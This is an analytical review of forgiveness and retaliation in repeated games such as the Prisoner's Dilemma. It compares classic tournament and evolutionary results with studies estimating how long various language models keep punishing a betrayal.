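The payoffs in Akata and colleagues' game are 10, 8, 5 and 0, which give ceilings of 0.6 and 0.75. The lower ceiling applies, so a player can forgive 60 per cent of defections, compared with a third under Axelrod's payoffs. The limit is higher because a player gains little by defecting and loses a lot when punished.

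The formula assumes an endless game. With a continuation probability of 0.9, which gives ten rounds on average, the ceiling falls to about 0.56. The ceiling reaches zero at 0.4, which is also the lowest continuation probability at which grim trigger can sustain cooperation. A player therefore has the most reason to be unforgiving when the game is likely to end soon.

*Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity and requires stronger levels of forgiveness* shows that the most generous strategy that can resist a lone constant defector is not always the one with the largest advantage over that defector. When a player's dealings with one partner do not affect its dealings with others, plain tit-for-tat, which has no generosity, has the largest advantage. The reasons to be generous are that players sometimes defect by accident and that some partners are worth keeping.

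With such partners, a little generosity helps a great deal. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) proves that two players always return to mutual cooperation if each uses a strategy from a broad class of cooperative equilibrium strategies and has some chance of cooperating after any defection by the other. Pairs of grim triggers and pairs of tit-for-tat players have no such guarantee. But fixed generosity forgives deliberate and accidental defections at the same rate, and Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, criticise it for being unable to adapt to the particular opponent.

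### Forgiveness in tournaments and populations

Much of forgiveness's good reputation comes from the tournaments that Axelrod began to report in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). He invited people to submit programs, had every program play every other, and ranked them by average score. Tit-for-tat won twice, and Axelrod attributed its success partly to its readiness to return to cooperation.

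In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving code for all 63 entries running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63 per cent of the repetitions. Otto Borufsen's entry, a variant of tit-for-tat that can break out of mutual defection and alternating revenge, won 31 per cent. The average cooperation rate was unusually high, at 75 per cent, partly because many entrants knew that tit-for-tat had won the first tournament and designed their programs to cooperate with it.

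The researchers then flipped 1 per cent of moves. Tit-for-tat lost its lead and finished behind Borufsen's program, which came tenth. The new winner cooperated in 61 per cent of rounds, less than the average entry (65 per cent) and tit-for-tat (70 per cent). Noise therefore favours players who can repair a relationship, but in a mixed field the most lenient player doesn't necessarily win. Knight and colleagues add that the test is a little unfair to the original entrants, many of whom would probably have included some error correction if the rules had mentioned noise. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) re-analysed the first tournament in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* and object more broadly that tit-for-tat's success depended on the tournament's design, the way of choosing a winner and the particular payoffs.

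In evolutionary simulations, strategies that earn more become more common, so a strategy must also do well against the strategies that remain as it spreads. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund ran one of these simulations in 1992 with a near copy of tit-for-tat and 99 random strategies that responded only to the opponent's last move. As Núñez Rodríguez and Neves describe it, strategies close to constant defection took over at first. The near copy of tit-for-tat then displaced them, and much later a generous strategy that forgave about a third of defections replaced everything else. Tit-for-tat's strictness helped it clear out the defectors but became a handicap once they were gone.

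Permanent retaliation, the strategy known as grim trigger, can also win. Zagorsky and colleagues simulated their turn-taking game with noise, starting from many random mixtures of 26 strategies. When cooperation gave the other player three times what the cooperator gave up, 77 per cent of the mixtures settled into a stable alliance made up mostly of Forgiver, and 18 per cent ended with only grim trigger. When the benefit was only twice what the cooperator gave up, grim trigger took over in 52 per cent of the mixtures.

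A population can get stuck refusing to forgive, even when everyone would gain if all its members switched to forgiving. Two grim triggers earned 28 points each, while two Forgivers earned 175 each. But a single Forgiver among grim triggers earned −13, because it kept offering cooperation to players who would never return it, so each player's best choice was still to refuse to forgive.

People also use unforgiving strategies such as grim trigger. In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) had participants state the strategies they wanted to use in an open-ended game. Always defect, tit-for-tat and grim trigger made up most of their choices, and the mix shifted systematically with the parameters of the game. But participants had perfect information about each other's past moves, so their choices are weak evidence of how willing people are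 to punish forever when a defection might have been an accident.

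## After one betrayal, how long would newer models keep punishing?

Pal and colleagues asked five models, all newer than GPT-4, how long they would punish a single betrayal, and the answers ranged from less than one round to the rest of the game. GPT-4o would never forgive the one-time defector, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would usually punish it until the end of a ten-round game.

### Asking about every outcome

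A game shows how a model reacts only to the outcomes that occur in it, and those depend partly on the model's own moves. GPT-4, for example, never faced mutual defection in its match with the one-time defector. Two models that both cooperate from the start see only mutual cooperation, however long they play.

Pal and colleagues avoided this problem by describing the outcome to the model instead of waiting for it to happen. Their prompt gives the payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0), tells the model what it and the other agent chose in the previous round, and asks for a single letter with no explanation. A separate prompt asks for the first move. Even a model that would never exploit a partner therefore has to choose a move for the round after doing so. The researchers put each of the five questions to each model 50 times, and the table gives the number of times it cooperated.

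| Model | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Nearest known strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay, lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat |

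Claude and GPT-4o match their strategies exactly, while the other three match theirs only roughly. Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift differ only in what they do after DC, when the player defected and the opponent cooperated, and GPT-5 falls almost halfway between them. Gemini roughly follows win-stay, lose-shift, but it returns to cooperation after fewer than half of mutual defections and sometimes opens with a defection.

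All five models always cooperate after mutual cooperation, and four of the five always retaliate when exploited. They differ most in what they do after they defect and the other player cooperates (the DC column), which determines when retaliation ends.

### From the answers to a length of punishment

Retaliation against the one-time defector, once begun, lasts 1/pDC rounds on average in a long game. A model that opened with cooperation begins to retaliate with probability 1 − pCD, and none of the five would start again after stopping, because they all cooperate after CC. The average number of punishing rounds is therefore

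(1 − pCD) / pDC.

For GPT-5 this is 1/0.54, or about 1.85 rounds. For Llama it is 0.74/0.98, or about three quarters of a round, because Llama does not respond to roughly one betrayal in four. The next table adds the chance that punishment continues unbroken through round ten and the average scores over ten rounds.

| Model | Average punishing rounds, long game | Chance of punishing through round ten | Model's score | Opponent's score |
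|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No end | 100% | 45 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 85% | 43.6 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 | 1.85 | 0.2% | 30.7 | 26.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 0% | 29 | 29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 0% | 28.5 | 29.7 |

These figures are calculated from the models' answers to prompts, not from games they played. The calculation assumes that a model many rounds into punishing would respond as it does to a prompt that shows only one round of punishment.

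The estimates for the longest punishments are the least certain, because they depend on very small probabilities. Gemini's single cooperative answer in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10 per cent, which would shorten its average punishment from fifty rounds to ten. GPT-4o gave no cooperative answers in 50, which would be unsurprising even if its true rate were a few per cent. GPT-5's average is more certain, at somewhere between 1.5 and 2.5 rounds.

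Gemini's row leaves out the nine trials in 50 in which it opened with a defection. Against the one-time defector, that opening leads to mutual defection (DD), after which Gemini cooperates in the next round 42 per cent of the time, whereas it never does so after being betrayed while cooperating. Win-stay, lose-shift also returns to cooperation more readily after mutual defection than after a one-sided betrayal.

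Pal and colleagues checked which strategies are equilibria, meaning that no opponent can earn more against the strategy than the strategy earns against itself. All five are equilibria in an endless game, but only GPT-4o's and Llama's remain so when the game has a 1 per cent chance of stopping after each round. Those two are the harshest and the gentlest of the five towards the one-time defector, so whether a strategy is an equilibrium does not reliably predict how long it punishes.

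### Showing the model two rounds

Pal and colleagues repeated the experiment with the last two rounds in the prompt, which showed the model whether its own defection was a punishment or unprovoked. These are the counts for the one-time defector, again out of 50.

| Model | Cooperates in round two, after the betrayal | Cooperates after one round of punishment | Cooperates after two rounds of punishment |
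|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 25 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 | 50 | 9 |

GPT-4o still never forgives. Gemini has a small chance of relenting after its first retaliation and, based on these counts, no chance after that, so its punishment would be permanent about 94 per cent of the time.

GPT-5's behavior changes most. After one round of punishment, it is as likely to stop as to continue, much as before. But if it continues, its history contains two rounds in which it defected against a cooperator, and it returns to cooperation in only one trial out of 50. It would therefore punish for a single round about half the time, and until the end of a ten-round game most of the rest of the time. On average, it would defect in nearly five of the nine rounds after the betrayal. The figure of 1.85 holds only if GPT-5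 is shown no more than the previous round.

This matters in practice because an agent would normally have more than one round of history. The extra round made GPT-5 harsher because the second punishment looks different from the first. Two rounds are still not a full history, and a model that could see the original betrayal followed by eight rounds of cooperation might respond differently again.

Claude's zero in the last column doesn't affect a one-time defector, because Claude always stops after its first retaliation. But it does qualify the description of Claude as forgiving. With one round in the prompt, Claude cooperated in all 50 trials after DC. With two rounds, it did so only when its defection had answered one by the other player. When both had been cooperating and Claude had then defected unprovoked, it defected again in all 50 trials. The original result therefore combined two cases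 in which Claude behaves differently.

This could lower scores if moves sometimes go wrong. Suppose two copies of Claude follow the two-round answers and one defects by accident. The outcomes then cycle through DC, DD, CD, DD, where the first letter is the move of the copy that slipped. The pair never returns to mutual cooperation, and each copy averages 1.75 points a round. Two players using Forgiver, which is what Claude's one-round answers amount to, would each average 2.5.

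Llama, by contrast, forgave more often when the betrayal came later. It cooperated after a first-round defection in only 3 of 50 trials, but after a defection that followed mutual cooperation in 38 of 50. It always defected if the other player had exploited it twice in a row. No other model ever cooperated in the round after a defection that broke mutual cooperation. GPT-5 did accept retaliation, however, cooperating in 46 of 50 trials when it had exploited the other player and the other player had then exploited it.

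### Mentioning that the game may end

The original prompt gives the length of the interaction only as "several rounds". In another set of trials, Pal and colleagues added one sentence giving the probability that the game would end after each round. The table shows how many times each model cooperated after DC.

| Model | No probability given | 1% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
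| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 0 or 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 27 | 43 | 42 | 39 | 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Llama barely punishes the one-time defector when the prompt gives no probability of the game ending, but when the prompt gives one, it follows grim trigger and would punish for ever. The size of the probability makes no difference. Even a 1 per cent chance has this effect, although it implies a longer game than "several rounds" suggests. Llama therefore appears to react to the mention of a probability rather than to the prospect of a shorter game. The mention may make the prompt look more like a textbook problem, for which grim trigger is a standard answer, but the experiment does not test that.

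GPT-5 comes closer to what theory predicts, since it forgives less as the game becomes more likely to end. Its average punishment rises from about 1.2 rounds at a stopping probability of 1 per cent to about 5.6 rounds at 50 per cent, where the game would usually end before the punishment did. But even GPT-5 reacts to the mere mention of a stopping probability, because it was more forgiving when told the chance was 1 per cent than when given no probability.

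Once the prompt states a stopping probability, GPT-4o begins to cooperate after some mutual defections, which moves it from grim trigger towards win-stay, lose-shift. How often it does so is unclear, because the study's supplement gives two conflicting sets of counts. At a stopping probability of 1 per cent, for example, one table has 17 cooperative answers out of 50 and another has 41. (Gemini's double entry in the table above has the same cause.) In both sets, GPT-4o never cooperates after DC, so it still punishes the one-time defector permanently.

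According to Pal and colleagues, the older GPT-4 defected in every round of supplementary tests by Akata and colleagues once the prompt gave a probability that the game would end, however small. GPT-4o reacted less drastically, still opening with cooperation in all 50 trials at each of the four probabilities.

### Making cooperation more expensive

The researchers also varied the number of points, x, that a player gives up by cooperating, testing every whole number from 0 to 10. If both players cooperated, each got 10 points, and if both defected, each got x. If only one defected, the defector got 10 + x and the cooperator got nothing. Cooperating therefore earns a player x fewer points than defecting, whatever the other player does. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma for values of x from 1 to 9.

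At x = 0, a player's move has no effect on its own score. A model that has just defected against a cooperator (DC) would lose nothing by returning to cooperation, while the other player would gain 10 points. GPT-4o still defected after DC in all 50 trials, and Gemini did so in 46. Profit therefore does not explain the continued defection, at least in this version. A habit of repeating a move that was just followed by a high score would explain it, because the model has just defected and received 10 points. So would a settled refusal to forgive. But GPT-4o returned to cooperation every time after mutual defection at x = 0, when both players had scored nothing, which favours the habit.

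GPT-5 became slower to forgive as the cost rose, returning to cooperation after DC in 32 trials at x = 1, 19 at x = 4 and 6 at x = 7. Its average punishment therefore grew from about one and a half rounds to more than eight, then shortened at the two highest costs that still make a dilemma. Llama forgave after DC in most trials at every cost, but the number of trials in which it overlooked a fresh betrayal varied with no clear pattern, from 13 at x = 2 to 30 at x = 3 and 5 at x = 5.

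Claude kept to Forgiver for every value of x from 0 to 9. Forgiver becomes exploitable once x exceeds 5, because a constant defector then averages 5 + x points against it, more than the 10 points for steady cooperation. At x = 9, with a 1 per cent stopping probability, about 90 per cent of randomly chosen memory-one opponents would earn more against Claude's strategy than that strategy earns against itself.

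Pal and colleagues nevertheless present Forgiver as the most successful strategy among the models. They ran the five inferred strategies against one another in tournaments for 15 versions of the experiment. They counted 12 wins for Claude when each strategy also played itself, and placed it in the top three every time. But the score tables in their supplement show Claude first, alone or tied, in seven of the 15, and last at x = 9 and at a stopping probability of 50 per cent. Its wins come in long games where a player gives up little by cooperating. A forgiving player would be expected to do well in such games, since a repaired relationship has time to produce benefits and exploiters gain little.

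### Why ten rounds of cooperation reveal nothing

The ten-round games between these models do not show whether newer models have become forgiving, because no model had a chance to respond to a betrayal. Only GPT-5 ever defected, and only in a known last round, so its partners had no next round in which to respond. GPT-4o, which would punish a betrayal forever, and Llama, which would hardly punish it, therefore made the same ten moves.

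In a separate test, Pal and colleagues asked each model 50 times to play a single round with no further interaction. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 defected every time, Gemini defected 42 times and Llama never did. A known last round of a repeated game offers the same incentives, yet Claude and GPT-4o cooperated in it. They evidently respond more to whether a game is repeated than to whether any rounds remain.

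The elicited strategies show how the ten-round games could have gone with a betrayal. In the simulated tournaments, where games last a hundred rounds on average, Gemini occasionally defects in the first round. Claude and GPT-4o both average 3 points a round against partners that open with cooperation. When Gemini opens with a defection, the published averages imply about 2.9 points a round for Claude and 3.0 for Gemini, because the two soon settle into cooperation. In such games against GPT-4o, Gemini gets 0.7 and GPT-4o about 2.2, because Gemini keeps trying to cooperate after mutual defection and GPT-4o exploits every attempt.

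### Models released since

All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones. No one appears to have published a repeat of the same elicitation on the newer models. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models wrote complete strategies in words and then turned them into code. Those strategies could in principle also show how long the models would punish a betrayal, but the study uses them to test whether aggressive or cooperative players take over a simulated population.

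The closest evidence on newer models comes from Affonso, who calculated how often each one cooperated after the other player's last move in actual games. He calls the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders because they cooperated after fewer than 3 per cent of defections, and suggests that they play something like grim trigger. That would fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, but his rates cannot confirm it because they combine CC and DC, the two outcomes in which the other player cooperated, and the length of a punishment depends only on the rate after DC.

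Llama 3.3 70B is the only model that both studies tested, and the results differ sharply. In Pal and colleagues' baseline answers, it cooperates almost every time after the other player has cooperated. In Affonso's games it did so 14.3 per cent of the time, less often than after a defection. Unlike Pal and colleagues, Affonso told his models that there would be ten rounds, showed them the whole history, allowed more randomness in their answers and pooled the Prisoner's Dilemma with other cooperation games. Any of these differences might explain the disagreement. Because of it, the punishment lengths calculated here are best treated as predictions, which someone could test by having the same five models play against the one-time defector.

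## How forgiving are models over whole games against varied opponents?

In actual games, most models respond to a defection by defecting. It is harder to tell how long they keep retaliating, because researchers report this less often than whether a model cooperates immediately after a defection. Published rates of immediate cooperation range from below 1 per cent to above 60 per cent. Some models near the bottom of that range still return to cooperation later in the game.

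### Random opponents

In *Nicer Than Humans*, the oldest of these studies, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round games with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The opponents cooperated at random with a fixed probability, regardless of what the model did. The researchers varied that probability from zero to one and ran 100 games at each setting.

All three models mostly defected against hostile opponents. Llama 2 switched to cooperation fairly abruptly when the opponent cooperated in roughly 60 to 70 per cent of rounds. GPT-3.5 changed more gradually and never reached full cooperation. Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds unless the opponent always cooperated, in which case it nearly always did too.

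The researchers also estimated which familiar strategy best explained each model's moves. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, the best match was always cooperate against opponents that cooperated in more than about 60 per cent of rounds, and grim trigger against the rest. For Llama 3, it was grim trigger against every opponent. The researchers' forgiveness score rises when a model cooperates after a defection and falls each time the model keeps defecting after the opponent returns to cooperation. On this score, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving of opponents that defected in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds, while Llama 3 rarely forgave any opponent.

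The match with grim trigger is weaker evidence of permanent retaliation than it seems. An opponent that cooperates 70 per cent of the time will, on average, first defect in about round three. From then on, grim trigger and always defect make the same moves, so they differ only in the first few rounds. The opponent also keeps defecting, so a model that is still defecting in round 50 may be responding to a defection in round 48.

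A model has no reason to forgive a random opponent, because the opponent's moves don't depend on the model's. If the opponent cooperates 70 per cent of the time, always defecting earns 3.8 points a round on average, while always cooperating earns 2.1. The models were told to seek the highest score in the long run, so Llama 3 played better by being harsh than Llama 2 did by forgiving.

Fontana and colleagues showed the models only the last ten rounds. They chose this limit after testing Llama 2 against an opponent that always defected. With the full history in the prompt, Llama 2 began to defect within about ten rounds, but gradually returned to full cooperation by the second half of the game. With a ten-round history, it kept defecting. Cooperating with a player that has defected fifty times in a row looks more like a failure to use a long record than like forgiveness. History length did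 not have this effect on Llama 3 or GPT-3.5.

### Matches that can end at any time

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, put language models into a population with ten classic strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. There were five phases. In each phase every player met every other, and players with higher scores gained copies in the next. The prompt gave the payoffs (again 5, 3, 1 and 0), the record of the match and the chance that it would end after each round. It told the model to maximise its total score and to give its reasoning before each move. The main runs used two small models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A final run put both into a population with Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, a random player and a program that infers its opponent's strategy.

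The researchers report cooperation rates after CD and after DC separately, so (1 − pCD)/pDC roughly estimates how long, on average, each model would punish a one-time defector in a long game.

| Model | Tournament | Cooperates after CD | Cooperates after DC | Average punishing rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10% chance of ending | 15.5% | 33.3% | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 25% chance of ending | 18.5% | 55.9% | 1.5 |
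| GPT-4o mini | 10%, random player in every phase | 23.4% | 45.1% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10%, three language models | 47.3% | 32.3% | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% chance of ending | 3.4% | 20.2% | 4.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% chance of ending | 1.7% | 12.8% | 7.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10%, random player in every phase | 11.0% | 18.8% | 4.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10%, three language models | 9.1% | 15.9% | 5.7 |
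| Claude 3 Haiku | 10%, three language models | 62.6% | 64.7% | 0.6 |

Gemini became less forgiving as matches got shorter, which makes sense for a player trying to score points, since renewed cooperation has less time to earn them. When each round had a 25 per cent chance of being the last, Gemini's retaliation would have outlasted the match about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent when the chance was 10 per cent. GPT-4o mini became more forgiving as matches got shorter.

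Payne and Alloui-Cros also tested matches with a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round. Gemini cooperated in only 2.2 per cent of its moves, and never after the first round of a match. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 95.7 per cent of its moves. After being exploited, it cooperated 16.7 per cent of the time, but that figure seems to be based on only six cases, because matches usually ended before it could respond.

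Each tournament ran only once, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

### A random player in every phase

In one tournament with a 10 per cent chance of ending, every phase included a player that cooperated or defected at random. Gemini cooperated after being exploited 11 per cent of the time, up from 3.4 per cent in the ordinary 10 per cent tournament, and GPT-4o mini did so 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 15.5 per cent. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that both models became more forgiving in a noisy environment.

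That conclusion is doubtful. The prompt contained only the history of the current match, so a model could not know that the population included a random player. Random players were also no more common, with six in total across the five phases of each tournament (2, 2, 1, 1, 0 in the ordinary one and 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 in the other). The rest of the population did differ. The program that infers its opponent's strategy grew to seven copies in the ordinary tournament and four in the other, while generous tit-for-tat stayed at two copies in the ordinary tournament and grew to four in the other. The models may have forgiven more often because they met different opponents, or by chance.

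Gemini's higher rate would also have done little to change the length of its punishments. It overlooked more betrayals, but once it began retaliating it was slightly slower to stop, and its average punishment stayed just under five rounds.

An unpredictable population also differs from execution noise, which can make a player defect when it meant to cooperate. A random player's defections are not accidents of this kind, so forgiving them does not restore a cooperative relationship. Zúñiga Bolívar used execution noise, flipping 10 per cent of moves in matches of 1,000 rounds. But the players were 75 prewritten strategies, so the results don't show how a model responds to an accident during play.

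### Twenty-five models against each other and 13 scripts

The broadest comparison, by Affonso, covers 7,668 ten-round games. They include four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which he pools with other cooperation games such as public goods games. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played one another, themselves and scripted strategies, with five games for each pairing. Nine stronger models played only the scripts, with one game each. Models faced 13 scripts in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The table gives percentages for six of the 25 models.

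| Model | Average cooperation | After the other cooperated | After the other defected | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.8 | 0.4 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

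Average cooperation fell across generations of OpenAI's small models but rose across generations of Google's Flash models. It dropped from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o mini to 6.3 per cent for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, though the larger GPT-5.4 reached 48.4 per cent. Among the Flash models, it increased from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated more than Gemini 2.5 Flash overall but was less forgiving, cooperating after only 0.3 per cent of defections compared with 11.1 per cent.

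Some of the differences in average cooperation come from the opponents. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, averaged 39.8 per cent against Opus 4.6's 71.5, and Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training makes its more capable models more cooperative. But Opus played only scripts, which cooperated in 72 per cent of the rounds it responded to, while Haiku's opponents cooperated in only half. If Opus had faced Haiku's mix of moves and responded at the same rates, it would have averaged about 54 per cent. (Part of the difference in the opponents' behaviour may itself be a response to the two models.)

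Affonso also breaks down cooperation in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma by scripted opponent. The strongest Claude models cooperated fully with the constant cooperator and far less with the constant defector, while the least cooperative models defected against everyone. The scripts include grim trigger and gradual, which punishes with longer and longer runs of defection. Both cooperate throughout if a model never defects first, so they can't test whether such a model forgives. They test how much a model loses by defecting first. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournament with a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 21.9 points a match against grim trigger and 37.7 against win-stay, lose-shift, although it cooperated at broadly similar rates, 70 and 79 per cent.

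Suspicious tit-for-tat is a better test of forgiveness. It defects in round one and then copies the model's previous move, so it starts like the one-time defector but can retaliate. Over ten rounds against it, a model using grim trigger would cooperate once, a model using tit-for-tat would cooperate five times, and a model that overlooked the first defection would cooperate all ten times.

### Do the Gemini 3 models hold grudges?

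Affonso counts a model as a grudge-holder only if it also cooperates after more than 60 per cent of the other player's cooperative moves. Tit-for-tat is a grudge-holder by this definition. GPT-4.1 also meets both conditions, but Affonso classes it with the Claude models as a strict reciprocator.

His round-by-round figures show that the label is too strong for Gemini 3 Pro. Under grim trigger, the number of games in which a model cooperates cannot rise from one round to the next. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 34 of its 61 games in round three and in 40 in round five, so in at least six games it defected in round three and cooperated in round five. Claude Opus 4.6's count also rose, from 51 of 72 games in round two to 57 in round five. These totals combine games against different opponents, so they don't show which opponents the models forgave, but they rule out permanent retaliation in every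 game.

Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro always defected in the last round, and GPT-4.1 almost always did, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57 per cent of games. People typically cooperate in 10 to 20 per cent of last rounds, according to the studies that Affonso cites. Gemini's last-round defections need not be retaliation, but they lower its measured rate of cooperation after the other player has cooperated, which makes it look less willing to return to cooperation than it was earlier in the game.

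### Why the studies seem to disagree

Payne and Alloui-Cros describe Claude as the most forgiving of the models they tested, with a 62.6 per cent chance of cooperating straight after being exploited. In Affonso's games, the comparable rate for Claude Opus 4.6 is only 4.5 per cent. The two models are generations apart and may differ in how readily they forgive. But a model with a low rate can still punish only briefly. Judging by its answers to Pal and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 would retaliate every time, but for only one round.

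The table shows how tit-for-tat and grim trigger would score on four common measures in a ten-round game against the one-time defector.

| Measure | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Can it detect permanent retaliation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation after the other player defects | 0% | 0% | No |
| Cooperation after the other player cooperates | 100% | 0% | Only if reported separately for such an opponent |
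| Cooperation after DC | 100% | 0% | Yes, if it is zero |
| Average cooperation | 90% | 10% | Only if reported separately for such an opponent |

Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, test language models against 240 classic strategies in games that last 50 rounds or have a 5 per cent chance of ending after each round. They measure niceness by cooperation in the first round, and forgiveness and retaliation by what a player does straight after a defection. They conclude that language models are nice, generous and ready to retaliate. The evidence is weak because the paper doesn't name the models, and its table of traits lists classic strategies rather than language models. Some entries in the table also contradict the paper's definitions. For example, suspicious tit-for-tat, which copies every defection, scores 100 for forgiveness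 and zero for retaliation.

*SODE* (2026) uses a related measure, the drop in cooperation between rounds that follow CC and rounds that follow CD. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both get the highest possible score, so the measure can show that a model retaliates but not whether the model ever stops.

Average cooperation is even harder to interpret when researchers pool results from different opponents. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round of a Prisoner's Dilemma, whether its prompt showed no past rounds or as many as 80. In Affonso's games, the same model averaged 19.9 per cent cooperation. A model may cooperate in every round because it forgives every betrayal or because nobody betrayed it. A low average may reflect one long punishment, frequent short ones, or a model that defects whatever its opponent does.

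Even the rate of cooperation after DC is ambiguous when it is averaged over many matches and falls between zero and one. Gemini 2.5 Flash's 20 per cent could mean that it had a one-in-five chance of returning to cooperation in each such round, or that it forgave some opponents quickly and others never.

Matching a model's moves to known strategies can identify grim trigger only if the list includes it and the opponent's moves distinguish it from the others. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compares models' moves in ten-round games with four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift. The list omits grim trigger, so a model playing it would match tit-for-tat against an opponent that always defects, and win-stay, lose-shift against the opponent that defects once. The study reports its matches only as resemblances,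 because several strategies often prescribe the same ten moves.

The one-time defector that Akata and colleagues used can show directly whether a model keeps retaliating until the end of the game, but a model also scores more by continuing to defect against it. Suspicious tit-for-tat removes that incentive. Affonso's public dataset includes every round that all 25 models played against suspicious tit-for-tat, so anyone could count how many rounds each model took to cooperate again.

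## Does it happen in games other than the Prisoner's Dilemma?

Models also refuse to resume cooperation in other games, but not always in retaliation, and in some games they lose points by refusing. Defecting always earns more in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not in every game. In the Stag Hunt, players earn most by hunting a stag together, but a player who doubts the others can hunt hares alone for a smaller, certain reward. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but both fare worst if neither does.

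The table shows what a player gains or loses in one round by defecting instead of cooperating. Defecting means hunting hares in the Stag Hunt and driving straight in Chicken.

| Game | If the other player has returned to cooperation | If the other player is still defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (T, R, P, S = 10, 8, 5, 0) | Gains 2 | Gains 5 |
| Stag Hunt (T, R, P, S = 3, 10, 3, 0) | Loses 7 | Gains 3 |
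| Chicken | Gains | Loses |

Permanent retaliation against the one-time defector would therefore earn an agent less than forgiveness in the Stag Hunt, but more in Chicken. Even in Chicken, the same policy would do badly against an opponent that never stopped defecting.

### Stubbornness in the Battle of the Sexes

In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones. In the traditional story, a couple chooses between football and ballet. If both choose football, the first player gets 10 points and the second gets 7. If both choose ballet, the first gets 7 and the second gets 10. If they choose differently, neither gets anything.

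People who play this game repeatedly often settle into taking turns. Akata and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 play ten rounds against a script that alternated between the two options, starting with the one GPT-4 preferred. GPT-4 chose its preferred option every time, so the two matched only in the odd-numbered rounds. GPT-4 earned 50 points and its partner earned 35. If GPT-4 had alternated too, each would have earned 85.

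GPT-4 was being stubborn rather than retaliating, because it made the same choice in round one, before the two players had ever disagreed, and again after every round in which they had matched. Models also fail to coordinate when there are no earlier rounds to retaliate for. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies of the same model played single rounds without communicating, and models with publicly available weights scored below the Nash equilibrium benchmark in the Battle of the Sexes.

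Holding out can make sense if it persuades the partner to give in. If this partner had switched to football for good after the first clash, GPT-4 would have finished with 90 points. If the partner had switched only after a second clash, GPT-4 would have had 80, less than it could earn by taking turns. From round six onwards, GPT-4 could not have gained by holding out even if the partner had given in immediately.

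By then GPT-4 could tell what its partner would do. When the researchers asked it to predict the partner's next move while it was playing, its predictions were correct from round five onwards. When they showed it the same game as an outside observer, they were correct from round three. Had it acted on its own predictions from round five, it would have matched its partner in rounds six, eight and ten and scored 71. (Asking GPT-4 to predict before each choice did get it to alternate.)

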